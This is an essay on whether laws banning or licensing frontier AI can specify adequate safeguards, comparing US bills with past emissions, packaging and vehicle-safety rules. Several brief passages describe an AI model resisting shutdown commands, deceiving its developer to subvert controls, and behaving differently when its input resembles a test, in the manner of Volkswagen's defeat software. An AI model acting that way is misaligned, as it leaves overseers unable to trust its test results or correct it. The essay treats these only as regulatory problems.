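# Banning or licensing frontier AI: can the law specify adequate safeguards?

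## Permission, prohibition and the problem of specifying a safeguard

A government can deal with a dangerous technology by forbidding it or by permitting it on conditions. American lawmakers proposed both approaches to AI in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas sought to outlaw superintelligence, which *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines mainly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead keep powerful models legal and have licensed private assessors judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate. That bill has three sponsors from each party, according to its entry in LegiScan's legislative database, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The ban is less likely to pass. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils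 bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered its chances slim in a Republican-controlled Congress.

The two bills are more alike than their titles suggest. Sanders and Casar would also ban some lesser systems with particular dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, but they propose only a pause for other advanced AI. Cappelletti reports that developers could deploy those systems with federal approval once a new federal department had written safety rules. So even under the ban bill, someone would have to do the hard part of either approach, which is to specify what a developer must do before it may go ahead.

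Both bills target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "Most capable" is hard to define in law, so legislators often use the amount of computing power used to train a model instead. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts an existing model).

A *prohibition* forbids an activity whatever safeguards the actor offers. It may be permanent or last until stated exit conditions are met. A *conditional permission regime* allows an activity only if the actor meets stated conditions. Such a regime need not require a licence issued in advance, although people tend to call all such regimes "licensing". An American carmaker, for example, certifies its own cars against federal crash-safety standards and remains responsible for them afterwards.

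### What a licence attaches to

A government that issues licences has to decide what each one covers. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the life of a frontier model into acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it. A regulator could grant one licence at the outset, with conditions covering every stage, or a separate licence for each stage. In Smith's illustration, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

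The regulator has different information when granting each of these licences. A licence for the developer depends on facts about the firm, such as its security and its record, from which the regulator can learn little about any particular model. A licence for a training run depends on a forecast, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The regulator can examine the finished model before licensing its release, but for some dangers that is too late. Smith's example is that a rival country could steal a model trained on a poorly secured computing cluster, even if the model is never released. A developer can also do harm with a model it uses only in-house.

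The current bills differ in which of these points they would control. The FRONTIER Act would license the assessors and require large developers to register. The ban bill would require firms to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). An earlier Senate bill, in the 118th U.S. Congress, would have put frontier models, chips and rented computing infrastructure under a single Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office.

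### One aim, six rules

A legislature that wants to stop AI models from helping anyone build a biological weapon could write that aim into law in at least six ways.

| Kind of rule | What it does | The biological-weapons version |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | Sets a result to achieve and leaves the means open | Novices with the model must do no better at a set of laboratory tasks than novices with a search engine |
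| Design mandate | Requires a particular device, material or technique | Every developer must run a filter that blocks requests about listed pathogens |
| Technology-forcing rule | Demands, by a deadline, a result or device that industry cannot yet deliver | From 2029, every model that the public can download must keep its safeguards even when a user retrains it |
| Approval regulation | Keeps a product off the market until a regulator accepts evidence from prescribed tests | No developer may release a model until the regulator accepts the results of a prescribed misuse trial |
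| Management-based regulation | Requires a firm to write, follow and revise its own plan for controlling a risk | Every developer must write, follow and revise a plan for preventing biological misuse |
| Prohibition | Forbids the activity whatever safeguards the actor offers | Nobody may build a model that is able to help design a biological weapon |

The performance standard leaves developers free to remove dangerous papers from the training data, train the model to refuse, or watch for suspicious accounts. But the rule-writer has to know what to measure, and must decide whether the chosen laboratory tasks track the ability to make a weapon, how much improvement over a search engine is tolerable, and whether a search engine is still the right baseline when other AI models are easily available. The FRONTIER Act addresses the last question by disregarding information that is publicly accessible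 in similar form, but only where the source is something other than a foundation model, the broad class to which frontier models belong.

A design mandate is easier to inspect, since inspectors only have to check that the required filter is running. But whoever drafts the mandate must already know that the filter stops real attackers and will keep stopping them after they have studied it. The drafters should also be fairly sure that nothing better will be available soon, because a developer with a better idea would still have to install the old filter.

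Rule-writers can adopt a technology-forcing rule before a working safeguard exists, but they need good reason to believe that industry could produce one by 2029, if required to, at a bearable cost. They must also know what the government will do if industry misses that deadline, because developers will base their investment on what they expect it to do.

Under approval regulation, a model stays off the market while the regulator doubts its safety. This is usually what people want when they call for an "FDA for AI", after the American drug regulator. Whoever writes the rules must know which tests predict real-world misuse and what results are good enough. A regulator could relax the prescribed tests and accept a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer then chooses much of the evidence, and the regulator must be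 able to find flaws in an argument made by people who know the model far better.

Management-based regulation requires the least knowledge at the start, which is a large part of its appeal. The developer writes the plan because it knows its own model best. But requiring a plan is meaningless unless someone can tell a good plan from a bad one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for these plans (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The official would also license *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private assessors that judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Fathom, a group that backs the bill, praises it because it does not "freeze a single testing method into statute". That is an advantage in a fast-moving field, but it also means that the assessors will need the knowledge that the legislature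 lacked.

A prohibition doesn't require anyone to know which safeguards work, because no safeguard is a defence, but the rule-writer must still know where the forbidden class begins. The ban bill has a clause much like the last row of the table. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", among them the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. To apply that clause, someone has to measure much the same thing as under the performance standard, but with the safeguards off. The rule-writer should also know what benefits the ban would prevent. A model capable enough in virology to help a weapon-maker could probably help a vaccine researcher too, and Casar himself has spoken with excitement about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs".

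### Specification uncertainty

*Specification uncertainty* means not knowing which written requirement would keep the harm acceptably low if developers met it. It can affect company promises as well as statutes. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Meta as promising to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely and safeguards were not in place. As quoted there, the promises do not specify which safeguards would be enough.

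Two other problems superficially resemble this one. Suppose a regulator requires a model to refuse 99 per cent of a large set of dangerous biology questions. A model passes, and a year later someone uses it to make a pathogen.

The test may have been wrong. If the assessors drew 200 questions at random, a model that would refuse only 98 per cent of the whole bank still had nearly one chance in four of passing. Or the firm may have broken the rule by submitting one version of the model and releasing another. But it may be that the model does refuse 99 per cent of the bank, the firm did everything the rule required, and the attacker got what he wanted through forty innocent-looking questions about fermentation. The specification is at fault only in this last case. Any harm that would remain with a perfect test and an obedient firm comes from the specification.

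Each problem needs a different remedy. A larger sample addresses the first: with 2,000 questions, the 98 per cent model would pass less than one time in a thousand. Inspections and fines address cheating. Neither remedy fixes the forty questions on fermentation, and a larger sample from the same bank would only make the regulator more confident in the wrong measure. In practice the categories can overlap. A developer that trains its model on the sort of question it expects in the bank may break no rule and cause no measurement error, yet make the bank a steadily poorer guide to what an attacker can extract.

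The *specification gap* is the share of real dangers that a rule's wording and tests do not cover. It differs from uncertainty, because the people writing a rule may know about a gap and accept it. Any threshold of computing power leaves a gap, since a dangerous model trained with fewer operations falls outside the law. The FRONTIER Act would allow the responsible official to raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not to lower it. This is odd, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing.

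Smith warned that underspecified requirements could leave critical gaps, while overbroad ones could entrench a handful of powerful companies or halt progress for no good reason. A single rule can have both faults if it imposes heavy duties in one area and none where the danger is.

### Evidence from older industries

AI law is too young to show how often specifications fail, so people on all sides of the argument look to other industries. Roll Call reports that Casar, defending mandatory rules, said voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry". Most of the evidence comes from environmental, drug and vehicle regulation. Together these fields have used every kind of rule in the table, some for more than half a century, and agencies and researchers have measured the results in tonnes of pollutant, adverse reactions and deaths per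 mile. Court judgments and agency files also record why rule-writers chose their wording, including wording that turned out badly.

The comparison has limits, which make the successes in those fields weaker evidence about AI than the failures. Most harms in those fields are bounded. A faulty brake kills people in and around the cars that have it, and a recall can stop the deaths. Pollution is a partial exception (lead from petrol reached nearly everyone), but that damage built up over years in which governments could act. Sanders worries about an AI catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured in one incident, or more than $1 billion in damage, and has no upper limit. A recall isn't always possible either. Smith points out that once a developer has put a whole model on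 the internet, anyone can download or modify it. Sanders and Casar use a different comparison, likening their maximum sentence of 20 years to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Crashes and drug reactions also happen often enough for regulators to count them. A regulator who tightens a braking rule can usually find out within some years whether deaths fell. AI catastrophes would, one hopes, be rare, so a run of years without one would prove little. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 26 per cent, ten years without one would still happen about one time in twenty (0.74 to the tenth power is roughly 0.05), so by the usual statistical standard such a decade only just rules that figure out. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents such as stolen models within 72 hours. Near misses like these provide some evidence, but someone would still have to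 argue how they bear on the chance of a catastrophe.

An AI model may behave one way when its input resembles a test and another way in use, whereas a pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy. Lawmakers have begun to allow for this. Under the FRONTIER Act, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside a test meant to draw out such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. Vehicle regulation has one famous parallel, the Volkswagen diesels whose software recognised an emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during it. But people wrote that software, so investigators could look for it and courts could punish the company. A developer whose model learned similar behaviour in training might not know about it. That is a problem for any rule that depends on test results, including a ban that relies on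 testing to determine what it covers.

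## Performance standards that require a result and test for it

Performance standards require a result rather than a method. They are almost as old as written law. The Code of Hammurabi, from ancient Babylon, required a builder to make a house's walls solid. Modern governments also favour the approach, and in 1993 President Clinton told American agencies to specify the performance they wanted, rather than how to behave, wherever they could. One advantage is that a firm free to choose its own method will look for the cheapest one. Another is that a rule that names no technology doesn't have to change when a better technology comes along.

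Hardly anyone has measured whether such rules work better than the alternatives. For *Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003) questioned officials from a dozen American agencies, searched the academic literature and asked an international mailing list, but found no systematic study comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still considered the reasons for using them "largely theoretical and conjectural". The evidence therefore comes mostly from individual cases, and it probably overrepresents failures, because scandals attract more study than rules that work.

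A regulator who writes a performance standard has to choose a harm, find a measurable proxy for it, fix a test procedure, set a pass mark and catch the firms that fall short. In the biological-weapons example, the harm is an attack, the proxy is novices' skill at laboratory tasks, and a model passes if novices do no better with it than with a search engine.

### Choosing a harm and something to measure

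A regulator that focuses on one harm can easily cause another. Coglianese calls this tunnel vision, and one of his examples in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) is the medicine bottle. American rules at first required only that the bottles be hard for children to open. Manufacturers produced bottles that adults also struggled to open, and many of those adults then left the cap off. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open the bottles. Europe made a similar trade-off with diesel cars. Diesel engines helped cut carbon dioxide because they use less fuel than petrol engines, but as Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions* points out, they also tend to emit more of the nitrogen oxides and soot that form smog.

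The result that a standard tests for may be closely or distantly related to the harm it is meant to prevent. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead contrast a rule that aims at preventing injuries from plane crashes with one that requires aircraft to have enough engine power to climb quickly. Inspectors can check the engines before the aircraft carries passengers, but an aircraft that climbs quickly can still crash. The rule on injuries covers every cause of injury, so nobody can confirm in advance that an airline has met it.

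This difficulty mostly disappears for smoke from a chimney, because a monitor can measure the emissions directly and continuously. For fires, oil spills and reactor accidents, the regulator can't wait for the result and has to accept a prediction, usually from a computer model. Whoever builds the model must decide how hot a burning building may get and how people will behave when they hear the alarm, and can't simulate every scenario. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead summarise a discussion among officials and researchers, one of whom worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm sincerely interprets its own model in the way that suits it. Few outsiders may understand the model well enough to object, and the government may then accept the firm's analysis too readily.

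### A test with real children

Child-resistant packaging has an unusually direct test. The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission's guide *Poison Prevention Packaging* (2005) explains that a 1970 law requires such packaging for a wide range of hazardous household products, including most oral prescription drugs. An assessor gives the package to a panel of children aged about four, who have five minutes to open it. An adult then shows them how it opens, and they have five more minutes, in which they may use their teeth. The design passes if at least 85 per cent of the children fail to open it before the demonstration and at least 80 per cent still haven't opened it by the end.

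That is about as close to the real event as an ethical experimenter could get, but researchers have disagreed about whether the rule worked. The economist Kip Viscusi reported in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that the 1972 cap requirement had no significant effect on aspirin poisoning rates, and that the trend in children's ingestion of painkillers had shifted upwards since then. He blamed a general loss of caution among parents. Some left the awkward caps off, and others trusted "child proof" bottles too much and kept medicines within reach, including products the rule did not cover. His *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985) found no clear benefit from the commission's rules in general, and concluded that any benefit was too small to estimate reliably.

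The commission's staff were much more positive. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* credits the packaging of aspirin and oral prescription medicine with saving about 700 children since the early 1970s. The staff adjusted this estimate for the general decline in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much medicine people took. In a 1996 study, Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the commission, also found a large fall in child deaths.

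These findings conflict less than they seem to. Viscusi's concern poisonings and ingestions, and a child who swallows two tablets adds as much to a count of ingestions as one who swallows forty, while the commission counted deaths. A cap that only slows a child down could leave the number of incidents almost unchanged and still prevent deaths, because a parent may walk in before the child has swallowed a fatal dose. The studies also cover different products and years. Viscusi was writing about painkillers barely a decade after the rule began, while the commission's estimate includes prescription drugs. Both had to estimate what would have happened without the caps, at a time when accidental child deaths were falling anyway.

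The commission was evaluating its own rule, which is a reason for some caution. But deaths are the harm that matters most here, so the rule probably succeeded. Viscusi could still be right about the parents. In one set of poisonings reported by CDC, the American public-health agency, someone had failed to close the cap properly in 18 per cent of the incidents. In others, the pills were loose or somebody had moved them to a different container. The children on the test panel always get a properly closed bottle, so a stricter pass mark would not protect a child who finds loose pills.

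### Engines that behaved differently in the laboratory

Emissions tests follow a fixed procedure so that anyone can repeat them and compare the results. The car's wheels turn on rollers while the car stays in place, and a driver follows a published profile of speeds. The American city test lasts 31 minutes and covers about 18 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres an hour. Publishing the procedure keeps the test fair, but it also lets every engine designer know in advance how the car will be tested.

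General Motors was exploiting a gap in emissions testing by 1991. Contag, Li and colleagues recount in *How They Did It* that the company fixed a stalling problem in its Cadillacs with a richer fuel mixture, which pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. The cars used the richer mixture only when the air conditioning was on, and regulators tested them with it off. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

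Makers of heavy truck engines did something similar on a far larger scale. Their laboratory test averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and turning force, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. The engines passed, but after some time on the open road, their computers switched to a setting that saved fuel and polluted more. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, then a record for the agency. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. They argue that the EPA could readily have anticipated what Volkswagen later did.

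Volkswagen's software was more elaborate. Contag and colleagues reconstructed it from the code and technical documents of the engine's control computer. Later versions stored up to seven test profiles, each with two curves showing the least and greatest distance a car on that test should have covered by any given time. If the car's actual distance fell outside those limits even once, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the drive. Once it had ruled out every stored test, it switched the engine to its dirtier road setting. A driver who joined a motorway at 100 kilometres an hour, for example, would cover the whole distance of the American city test in 11 minutes instead of 31, well outside the limits for that test.

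So the software treated a drive as a possible test until it had ruled one out. It did so immediately if the air pressure or the engine's starting temperature was wrong for a test. This default made sense for cheating, because misclassifying a real journey as a test only made the car run clean for longer than it had to, whereas missing a real test would have meant failing in front of the regulator.

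Volkswagen had a motive for not using the clean test setting on the road. Sending exhaust gas back through the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the soot filter. New York's attorney general alleged that in normal use the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles, when Volkswagen had to meet a standard of 120,000. According to U.S. charges that DieselNet summarises, Volkswagen's engineers suspected that too much driving in the test setting was breaking exhaust parts. In 2014 they changed the software to start cars in the road setting and to detect tests better by checking the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers.

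Researchers found the discrepancy by testing cars on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three diesel cars with portable emissions-measuring equipment and drove them through Californian cities, along highways and up a mountain road. Two of the cars also took the standard test in a state laboratory, where they emitted about half the permitted nitrogen oxides or less. On the road, one of them emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The worse car emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Cold starts, which increase emissions, could not explain the difference, because the laboratory test included one and the road tests began with warm engines.

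Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. But the study gave regulators a lead, and it was cheap, with a project award of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). By then Volkswagen had been selling the cars for years. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts approximately 590,000 in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, that emitted up to 40 times the standard. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, in addition to a separate multi-billion-dollar settlement. Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, estimated that the excess emissions up to 2015 would cause 59 early deaths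 in the country, with a range of 10 to 150.

Soon after the scandal broke, the EPA announced that it would begin screening cars for such software. An agency can do this by varying the test so that nobody can program an engine for it. This makes the test less repeatable, and a firm that fails may complain that it never knew the conditions. Investigators can also read the code. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched 926 versions of the engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406. In a Fiat, they found a simpler device, a timer that made the car clean out its nitrogen oxide trap less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, by which time the European test, which took about 20 minutes, would have ended.

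### Passing the test without breaking the law

Volkswagen's fraud accounted for only a small part of the gap between laboratory and road emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the Californian road tests, published results for 11 major vehicle markets (ICCT 2017). Diesel cars and vans that met the limits in the laboratory emitted on average 2.3 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in real use, and heavy vehicles 1.45 times. The excess caused an estimated 1,100 deaths in the United States in 2015, mostly because of heavy vehicles. The estimate of 59 deaths from Volkswagen's fraud over eight years may rest on different methods, but not different enough to explain such a large difference.

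Official fuel consumption figures in Europe became less accurate with even less fraud. The ICCT and the economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee both documented a widening gap between cars' fuel consumption in the official test and on the road. Most of the gap came from manufacturers lawfully using the leeway in the test rules. For instance, running the test at the warm end of the permitted temperature range and fully charging the battery beforehand each lowered the measured consumption slightly without saving customers any fuel.

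Coglianese compares this practice to teaching to the test, and he sees nothing wrong in principle with a firm meeting a standard in the way that suits it best. It is still harder for a regulator to deal with than cheating, because the regulator can't fine a firm that hasn't broken the rule. The regulator has to rewrite the test, probably against the wishes of firms that have invested in the old one, and the official figures keep improving in the meantime. From 2017, the European Union introduced a more realistic fuel test and added a road test for nitrogen oxides.

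The truck engines and Volkswagen's cars could pass because the test covered only part of what the vehicles would do in use. Software made that weakness far worse, but the test would have had it anyway. The third car in the Californian study met the standard on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads, and the city test that regulators relied on has no such hills.

### Setting the pass mark

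To set a pass mark properly, a regulator must know how much harm each level of the stand-in causes. For air pollution, that means knowing how many people fall ill at each concentration, which scientists sometimes understand poorly. Some regulators instead base the mark on what known technology can achieve. Firms can then meet it, but any amount of danger may remain.

Regulators can also write a performance standard without a number. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead give the example of plants growing beside a railway. A loose rule requires the railway to stop the plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tight rule requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track. An inspector can check the tight rule with a tape measure, but it allows dry brush at four feet, which can still catch fire. The loose rule covers that brush, but the railway and the inspector may disagree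 about what counts as a hazard, and they may not learn who was right until there is a fire.

New Zealand's building code of the early 1990s required outside walls to provide adequate resistance to moisture but did not say how much was adequate. Builders put up houses with plaster-like cladding over untreated timber frames. Water got in behind the cladding and could not easily get out, so the frames rotted out of sight. The Regulatory Review names the performance-based approach as one contributor to the disaster. The political scientist Peter May, who studied the affair in 2003, stressed the lack of accountability. His emphasis seems right, because a rule that uses a word like "adequate" leaves someone to judge what it means, and it can work only if that person knows enough to judge and has to answer for the judgement. The rot also took years to show, so builders and inspectors repeated the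 mistake in house after house before they had reason to suspect it.

### When a performance standard works

Side-impact tests for cars avoid most of these problems. Since the 1990s, American regulations have required new cars to pass a test in which a moving barrier, built to crush like the front of another car, strikes the side at an angle. Instruments in dummies record how hard the chest and pelvis are hit, which is very nearly a measure of the injury itself, and the collision resembles a common one at road junctions. A manufacturer can tune a car to that barrier and speed, but a stronger door also helps at other speeds, whereas Volkswagen's software cut emissions only in the laboratory.

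Side impacts are also common, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which wrote the rule, could compare deaths in cars from before and after the change. It credited the improvements with saving lives. Experience can reveal a bad test as well. The first American airbag test used dummies the size of an average man, and regulators corrected it after airbags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults.

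A performance standard is therefore most likely to work when what it measures is close to the harm, the test resembles actual use, and the harm appears soon enough for someone to correct the rule. The emissions rules met the first condition reasonably well, since the test measured nitrogen oxides, which do the damage. However, the test did not resemble actual use. New Zealand's rule directly targeted the harm but had no adequate test, and the damage stayed hidden too long for anyone to learn from it quickly.

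A rule that falls short on one of these can still do a lot of good if the harm accumulates. After the truck-engine scandal the EPA issued much stricter rules, and Cooke (2026) writes in *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack* that these rules have significantly reduced soot and nitrogen oxides from trucks over two decades. He works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for such rules, but simple arithmetic supports his claim. If a regulator cuts a limit by 90 per cent and trucks then exceed the new limit by 45 per cent, as heavy vehicles did on average in the ICCT's figures, their emissions are still more than 85 per cent below the old limit.

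That reasoning doesn't apply to a harm that a single failure can cause. Even if a model refuses nearly every dangerous request, one of the answers it does give could be enough to start a pandemic. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead suggest that where the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well, it may be better to require that technology. They also describe a mixed rule for American railways, which requires passenger cars to have a structure that absorbs crash energy and specifies how much it must absorb.

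## Design mandates that require a particular safeguard

A design mandate lets the regulator avoid the hardest parts of a performance standard, which helps most when the harm is hard to measure. For example, an inspector can check that a power station has equipment to clean its exhaust without knowing how many people downwind will fall ill.

A design mandate fixes in law what its drafters knew when they wrote it. Firms then have little reason to look for a better safeguard. If the drafters chose one that does little good, inspectors who check only whether it is in place may not notice.

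### Scrubbers and the coal they favoured

Coal contains sulphur, which becomes sulphur dioxide when the coal burns. A power station can reduce its emissions by burning coal with less sulphur, or by passing the exhaust through a scrubber, which removes the gas chemically. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, most new American coal plants had to remove 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust, or 70 per cent if their emissions were very low. This in effect required scrubbers, although it looks like a performance standard. A plant that burned low-sulphur coal without a scrubber would produce less sulphur dioxide but remove none of it from the exhaust.

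Requiring scrubbers could favour the dirtier plant. Suppose one plant burns coal that would release 10 pounds of sulphur dioxide per unit of heat, and its scrubber removes 90 per cent. It emits one pound and complies. Another plant burns coal that releases only 0.9 pounds, but it breaks the law because it has no scrubber. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, says the requirement was meant to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulphur coal by making utilities less likely to switch to cleaner coal from elsewhere.

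The best-known critics of the rule were Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School. Their book *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (Ackerman and Hassler 2008, first published in 1981) describes the act in its subtitle as a "Multibillion-Dollar Bail-Out for High-Sulfur Coal Producers". According to the Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act*, they argued that the standards would cost consumers tens of billions of dollars unnecessarily and leave the air in many populous areas dirtier than other standards would. A strict rule can make the air dirtier if it applies only to new plants. A scrubber could add $100 million to the cost of a new plant, so utilities had a strong reason to keep their old, unscrubbed ones running.

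In 1990 Congress repealed the 90 per cent requirement and set up a trading programme. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and a plant that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare permits to one that could not. Utilities could choose how to cut emissions. In the first year, by one estimate that Popp cites, scrubbers accounted for about 45 per cent of the reductions and fuel switching for the rest. Railway deregulation also happened to help, because it had made low-sulphur coal from the western states much cheaper to ship.

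Economists generally expect a market of this kind to encourage more invention than a mandate does. Popp found that the number of American patents for controlling sulphur dioxide instead peaked before trading began. He then matched the patents to records of 180 scrubbers to see what the inventions had achieved. Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but barely changed how much gas they removed, while patents from the 1990s lowered running costs and increased removal. He estimated that a typical year's patents under the 1977 rule raised the removal rate of new scrubbers by 0.02 percentage points four years later, compared with 1.58 points for a year's patents in the 1990s.

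The equipment that plants bought shows the same pattern. Of the scrubbers installed under the 1977 rule, 44 per cent removed exactly the required 90 per cent and only 17 per cent removed more. Of those installed under the 1990 law, 73 per cent removed at least 95 per cent. A scrubber that removes 95 per cent lets through half as much gas as one that removes 90 per cent.

Popp tested whether the older inventions had simply taken a long time to reach the market. Even when he assumed that a patent has its greatest effect after 17 years, the older patents barely raised removal rates. A stronger objection is that only 26 scrubbers in his data came under the 1990 law, and many of their owners had chosen scrubbing over cleaner coal. Those owners may have been the ones with the most to gain from a very good scrubber.

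Popp estimated that an average pre-1990 patent saved the industry about $6 million, roughly four times what the research behind it cost. Utilities or equipment makers kept those savings unless they passed them on to customers, and the research didn't make the air any cleaner. The mandate specified exactly how well a scrubber had to perform, so engineers worked on meeting that standard at a lower cost.

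### Steering columns and seat belts

In the early 1960s, a car's steering column was essentially a rigid pole attached to the front of the vehicle. In a head-on crash, the driver flew forward onto it while the crumpling front of the car pushed it back towards him. Engineers replaced the pole with tubes that slide into one another and a section that crushes at a force most healthy adults can survive. Federal rules from January 1968 limited the force and how far the column could move, so formally they too were performance standards. But carmakers had already developed the collapsible column, and General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors had put it in all the 1967 cars they built in North America.

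To measure the effect, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) compared 1966 cars with 1968 cars. Driver deaths in frontal crashes fell by 13 per cent relative to deaths among passengers, who rarely hit the steering column, and by 11 per cent relative to driver deaths in other kinds of crash. NHTSA took the average, about 12 per cent.

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) uses such estimates to calculate that safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Kahane's shorter paper of the same title credits seat belts with 329,715 of these and collapsible steering columns with 79,989. It illustrates the method with 1,000 drivers who die in frontal crashes in cars with 1960 technology. Collapsible columns would have reduced the deaths to 879, adding belts with shoulder straps would have reduced them to 510, and adding airbags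 as well would have reduced them to 381. The model works backwards from the deaths that did occur, removing one device at a time.

These figures measure the effect of the devices rather than the mandates, so they include lives saved by equipment that carmakers installed before any rule required it. Kahane also points out that if deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter driver licensing. Even with a generous discount for both, no other mandate discussed here saved nearly as many lives.

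Seat belts also show that requiring a safeguard may do little by itself. American cars had to have front belts from 1968, but in 1982 only 11 per cent of drivers wore them. Use rose most between 1984 and 1987, when 29 states began to enforce laws that required people to wear belts. By 2012, 86 per cent of front-seat occupants wore them. Regulators had meanwhile pursued restraints that would protect occupants automatically.

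The rules for rear seat belts in American cars show the harm of mandating a design too early. From 1968 they required a belt at every rear seat, but a lap belt was enough. A lap belt keeps people inside a car that rolls over, and Kahane reports that it cut rear-seat deaths in rollovers by 76 per cent. But in a frontal crash the upper body folds over the belt. Rear passengers with lap belts suffered life-threatening abdominal injuries in these crashes at three times the rate of those with no belt, and on balance the belts prevented no deaths. By the 1974 model year, all American cars without automatic belts had the better three-point design in front, yet as late as 1987 more than 90 per cent of new cars and light trucks still had only lap belts in the back.

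### The brake light that drivers got used to

The extra brake light in the middle of a car's rear window was meant to help the driver behind notice braking sooner, and it had better trial results than most safety devices get. According to the Transportation Research Board, the first large trial began in 1975 and tested four arrangements of lights on 2,100 taxis in the Washington area. Taxis with the central light had 36 per cent fewer rear-end collisions per million miles than ordinary ones. The reduction was 35 per cent in a trial with telephone-company cars and 34 per cent in one with New York taxis. NHTSA predicted a 33 per cent reduction and required the light on new cars from September 1985.

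The long-run benefit was about an eighth of what the trials had found. Kahane and Hertz (1998), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps*, used police records from eight states to compare cars from just before and just after the change. The light reduced rear impacts by 8.5 per cent in 1987, 7.2 per cent in 1988, and an average of 4.3 per cent from 1989 to 1995. It had little or no effect on fatal crashes. Farmer (1996), in *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps*, found that the light reduced insurance claims by 5 per cent from 1986 to 1991.

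Some of the decline may come from differences in the data, since the trials relied on participants' own reports and the later studies on police records. But Kahane and Hertz doubted that this could explain such a large fall, and the most likely reason for the rest is that drivers got used to the light. It was startling during the trials because hardly any other cars had one, but it became familiar, and so less effective, as the mandate put one on every new car.

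Crashes involving several vehicles support this explanation. In 1987 the light seemed to work best in pile-ups, perhaps because drivers could see it through the windows of the car in front. By 1989–95 it prevented only 2.5 per cent of rear impacts in crashes of three or more vehicles, compared with 5.5 per cent in two-vehicle crashes. Drivers can more easily ignore a familiar light two cars ahead than one directly in front. The 1986 figure fits less well. The lights were rarest then and should have been most effective, but the estimate is only 5.1 per cent, which Kahane and Hertz admit is lower than they had expected.

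*The High Mounted Brake Lamp* (1999) attributes the disappointment partly to the lack of a valid theory of driver performance. That seems fair, because the trials showed that the light worked in those fleets but not why, so nobody could tell whether it would keep working once every car had one. The mandate was still a good bargain. The light cost $13.60 a car, and Kahane and Hertz expected it to prevent $655 million of damage a year for an annual cost of about $206 million, before counting any injuries. A more expensive device could easily have failed to pay for itself after such a fall in effectiveness.

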